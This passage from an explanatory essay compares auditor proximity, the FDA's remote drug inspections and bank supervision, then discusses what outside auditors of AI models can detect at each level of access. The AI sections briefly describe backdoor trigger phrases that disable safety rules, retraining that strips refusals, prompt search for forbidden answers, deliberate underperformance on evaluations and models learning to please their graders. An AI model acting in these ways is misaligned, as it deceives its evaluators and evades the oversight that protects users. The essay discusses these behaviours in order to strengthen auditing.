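But a company that wants to overstate its profits may look for a distant auditor, and local auditors may turn away a company they know to be in trouble. Either would produce the same pattern even if distance did no harm. Choi and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only audit offices that had both local and distant clients. The effect for the simplest companies shrank by about a third and became less statistically certain. Jensen, Kim and Yi (2015), in *The geography of US auditors*, also found better accruals when the auditor was closer,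 after adjusting for fees and how companies choose auditors. Such adjustments can only partly replace evidence from an event the companies don't control, such as an office closure.

Accruals are also an indirect measure, since an unusual figure may be honest. Choi and colleagues found no relationship between distance and a more drastic judgment, whether to warn that a company may not survive. The signs of approaching bankruptcy may be plain enough in the accounts for a distant auditor to see.

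### Drug factories on a video call

In March 2020, the pandemic forced the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to stop most of its factory inspections. According to GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024), a review by the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, the FDA carried out 1,671 drug inspections in the 2019 fiscal year but only 365 in 2021. That year it also requested and reviewed records remotely nearly 600 times to gather information it would normally have collected on site. It used live video for only nine evaluations in three years.

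On a video call, the factory's staff hold the camera, so FDA investigators can't be sure they have seen everything that matters. They are in the same position as the dermatologists who saw only the skin marks someone else had photographed. Thick walls and machinery also interfered with the Wi-Fi, and investigators had to work in the middle of the night, US time, to inspect factories in Asia.

The law makes the camera problem worse because video evaluations are voluntary. The FDA can take action if a factory refuses to let a visiting investigator photograph a machine, but not if it refuses to point the camera at the same machine during a video call.

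The FDA's mandatory reviews of records were slow. Some factories didn't understand what the agency wanted and sent far too many documents, or the wrong ones. A phone call could have cleared up much of this confusion, but investigators mostly used email because, according to FDA officials, a live conversation would have turned the mandatory review into a voluntary evaluation.

Remote reviews seem more useful when the FDA has a narrow question. After tests found toxic methanol in hand sanitiser, the FDA sent about 700 requests to manufacturers to check whether they were testing for contaminants. It sent about 170 more after contaminated liquid medicines were linked to over 300 deaths abroad, mostly of young children. Whether a factory has run a required test is hard information, which a reviewer can check remotely unless someone has falsified the records. The FDA could also act when a company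 failed to answer, such as by having its products stopped at the border.

All ten current and former investigators GAO interviewed preferred to inspect in person except in limited circumstances, such as when a drug application names a factory with a good record. Their experience is valuable, but it doesn't measure how often remote reviews miss problems, and neither do the inspection totals. The share of inspections that found problems serious enough for official action rose from 13% in 2019 to 30% in 2021. According to FDA documents, this may be because more inspections were following up specific concerns, such as complaints about a product. The number that found such problems fell from roughly 217 to 110, and nobody knows how many of the missing cases the remote reviews caught.

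A small international pilot of "hybrid" inspections could help answer this. In these inspections, one country's regulator visits the factory while others join by video. By May 2024 the FDA had taken part in two, once on site and once remotely. If the on-site and remote teams wrote down their findings before talking to each other, regulators could count the problems that only the on-site team noticed. The remote team might also find some that the on-site team missed.

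The FDA now uses both remote assessments and site visits. It issued its final guidance on remote assessments, *Conducting Remote Regulatory Assessments*, in June 2025. That September, it finalised separate guidance on alternatives to visiting a factory before approving a drug (Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA finalizes guidance on alternative inspection tools*). It also made more unannounced visits to factories in India and China in the 2026 fiscal year than the year before, according to RAPS's *FDA unannounced foreign inspections in China and India increased in FY 2026*. A surprise visit can show inspectors a factory on an ordinary day, which a company can avoid showing them if it has time to choose its documents or plan a video tour.

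### The case for keeping auditors away

Travel takes up inspectors' time and drives experienced people out of the job. One FDA investigator spent 41 hours in transit to reach an inspection in China, and officials told GAO that travel was the biggest reason investigators left. Turnover in the main group was 22% a year in 2022 and 2023, and by May 2024 about 63% of investigators had been hired within the previous five years. An agency that insists on visiting every site may therefore send people who don't yet know what to look for.

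Inspectors can also cover more sites by working remotely. FDA officials say that a remote assessment takes about as long as an inspection, excluding travel. If each takes five days and travel adds three days to each inspection, an investigator could assess eight factories remotely in 40 days or visit five. Suppose the factories are equally risky, and investigators find 80% of serious problems when they visit and 60% when they work remotely. The investigator would then find more problems in total by working remotely. A visit is still better for a single factory under strong suspicion.

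The main argument for distance, however, is that it keeps supervisors independent. Supervisors who see the same bankers every week may come to sympathise with them, or hope to work for them. Economists call this regulatory capture. Lim and colleagues quote a 2013 OCC report on staff who had spent many years at one bank: "Examiners may get stale and become too familiar with the mid-management". They also describe a study by Agarwal and colleagues, in which state and federal supervisors took turns examining the same banks. The state supervisors were more lenient, apparently because they worried more about the local economy.

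An error comes to light only if the auditor both notices and reports it. If a local auditor notices 80% of errors but reports only 70% of those, 56% come to light. A distant auditor who notices 60% and reports 95% of them does slightly better, at 57%. In the American bank studies, the advantage of being close outweighed any capture. But Choi and colleagues cite two studies from China in which local auditors did worse work, because local governments often controlled the companies and had influence over the auditors too.

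Central supervision can also be more consistent. In late 2014, the European Central Bank took over direct supervision of 130 of the European Union's most important banks. Studies summarised by Lim and colleagues found that these banks then lent less and relied less on borrowed money than banks that stayed under national supervisors. A central supervisor can compare large banks and make it harder for them to exploit differences between countries' rules. Knowing a local property market also matters less when supervising a bank that operates in many countries.

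### What an AI auditor can learn from each kind of access

An outside audit of an AI model depends first on what the company lets the auditor see, whether the auditor is thousands of miles away or in the next room. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between sending a model questions, examining its internals, and studying how the company built and uses it. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

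| Access | What the auditor can do | An error it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Queries alone | Send prompts and read the answers | A medical chatbot gives wrong doses when people write in Portuguese |
| Model internals | Inspect the model's calculations and retrain it | A secret phrase makes the model ignore its safety rules |
| Documents, staff and deployment data | Read training records, interview engineers and study real use | The model saw the test questions in training, so its score is too high |

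Queries can reveal a great deal, and they test the behaviour that users encounter. But an auditor can try only a tiny share of all possible prompts. If the secret phrase consists of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion possibilities. Trying them all would take more than 340,000 years at a million prompts a day.

An auditor with access to the model's internals can search for faults with less guesswork. Software can calculate how small changes to the prompt would affect the answer, then repeatedly choose changes that make a forbidden answer more likely. The auditor can also retrain the model slightly to see whether it has lost a dangerous ability or only learned to refuse. A model that refuses to explain how to make a poison may explain it after a little retraining. This test matters if someone could steal the model or if the company plans to release it for anyone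 to modify. Both methods can miss hidden faults.

Anyone who has a complete copy of a model can also ask it questions, so by Blackwell's test, access to internals is at least as informative as queries for an ideal auditor. Documents and staff can't be ranked against the other two in this way. An engineer may remember that someone left the test questions in the training data, which might be very hard to discover from the model, but may know nothing about the wrong doses in Portuguese.

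Deployment data can reveal errors that aren't in the model. Penda's staff had to visit its clinics in Nairobi to learn that some warnings came after the patient had left the consultation. New York's auditors needed police records to find out how often a gunshot alert led to evidence of a shooting. An AI company might also test a model with a safety filter on and sell it to some customers with the filter off. An auditor who had only the tested version would approve a product those customers don't use.

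A model's internals are hard information in one sense, because they are numbers that a company could send anywhere. A specialist abroad with secure access could study them as well as someone in the building. Soft information is harder to gather from a distance. For example, an engineer may mention over lunch that the team rushed a test, or look uncomfortable when someone asks about it. If being on site helps AI auditors as it seems to help bank examiners, it will probably be through conversations like these.

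### What outside evaluators could see in 2025 and 2026

Outside evaluators have had quite different levels of access. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models mainly through queries, with some outer safeguards relaxed to keep them from interfering with the tests. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* described the results that August.

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, had more information when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release. According to *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5* (2025), OpenAI let METR read the model's written reasoning, which could help METR notice if the model was deliberately underperforming. OpenAI also answered questions about how it had trained the model. But METR had to rely on OpenAI's word for some background facts, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve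 the report before publication. Requiring this approval can protect trade secrets, but it also lets the company influence what the public learns.

In the 2026 experiment by Højmark and colleagues on whether models learn to please their graders, the outside organisation Apollo Research worked with OpenAI to study versions of o3 from different stages of training. Testing only the finished model couldn't have shown how its preference for the grader had grown. But this was a joint research project that OpenAI could have declined, and an audit that a company can refuse has the same weakness as the FDA's video calls.

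Casper and colleagues recognise that deeper access could help someone steal a model or leak trade secrets. They suggest that auditors could work through restricted software or in secure rooms on the company's premises, under legal duties like those of financial auditors. An auditor could then test the model's internals without taking a copy away. Companies would still pay for the equipment and staff time, and leaked research plans could harm them even if the model stayed safe.

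### Government evaluators inside AI companies

The SAFE AI Act, a proposed American law, would go further by placing government evaluators inside AI companies, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). In early December it was a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

The bank studies offer only limited support for this idea. They compare examiners who travel to small banks from a nearby office with those who travel from further away. The largest AI companies are more like the international banks that came under central supervision in Europe, which became more cautious under a less local supervisor. A resident evaluator also spends far more time with the company than a visiting examiner does, so the OCC's warning about staff becoming too familiar applies more strongly.

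Capture could be especially hard to prevent in AI. Few people have the skills to evaluate the most advanced models, and the companies they would evaluate are also likely employers. The government could move evaluators to a different company every year or two, but each move would lose some of the soft information that justified placing them inside a company. A mandatory wait before they could take an industry job would protect their independence, though it might also make them harder to recruit.

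Dividing the work could reduce the risk. Resident evaluators could gather evidence and raise concerns, while a central team that has never met the company's staff decides how to respond. Stein's model suggests that the central team would find it hard to judge a concern based on an impression. But the evaluator could often use the impression to decide which evidence to request. If an engineer seems nervous about a test, the evaluator can ask for the original results and send them to the central team.

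Evaluators would need the legal power to make such requests. Without it, they could be in the building every day and still see only what the company chose to show them. The government could also check whether residence was worth the cost and the risk of capture. For a few models, a remote team with the same access would write its own report before seeing the residents' findings, and the government would then investigate every problem that only one team had found.
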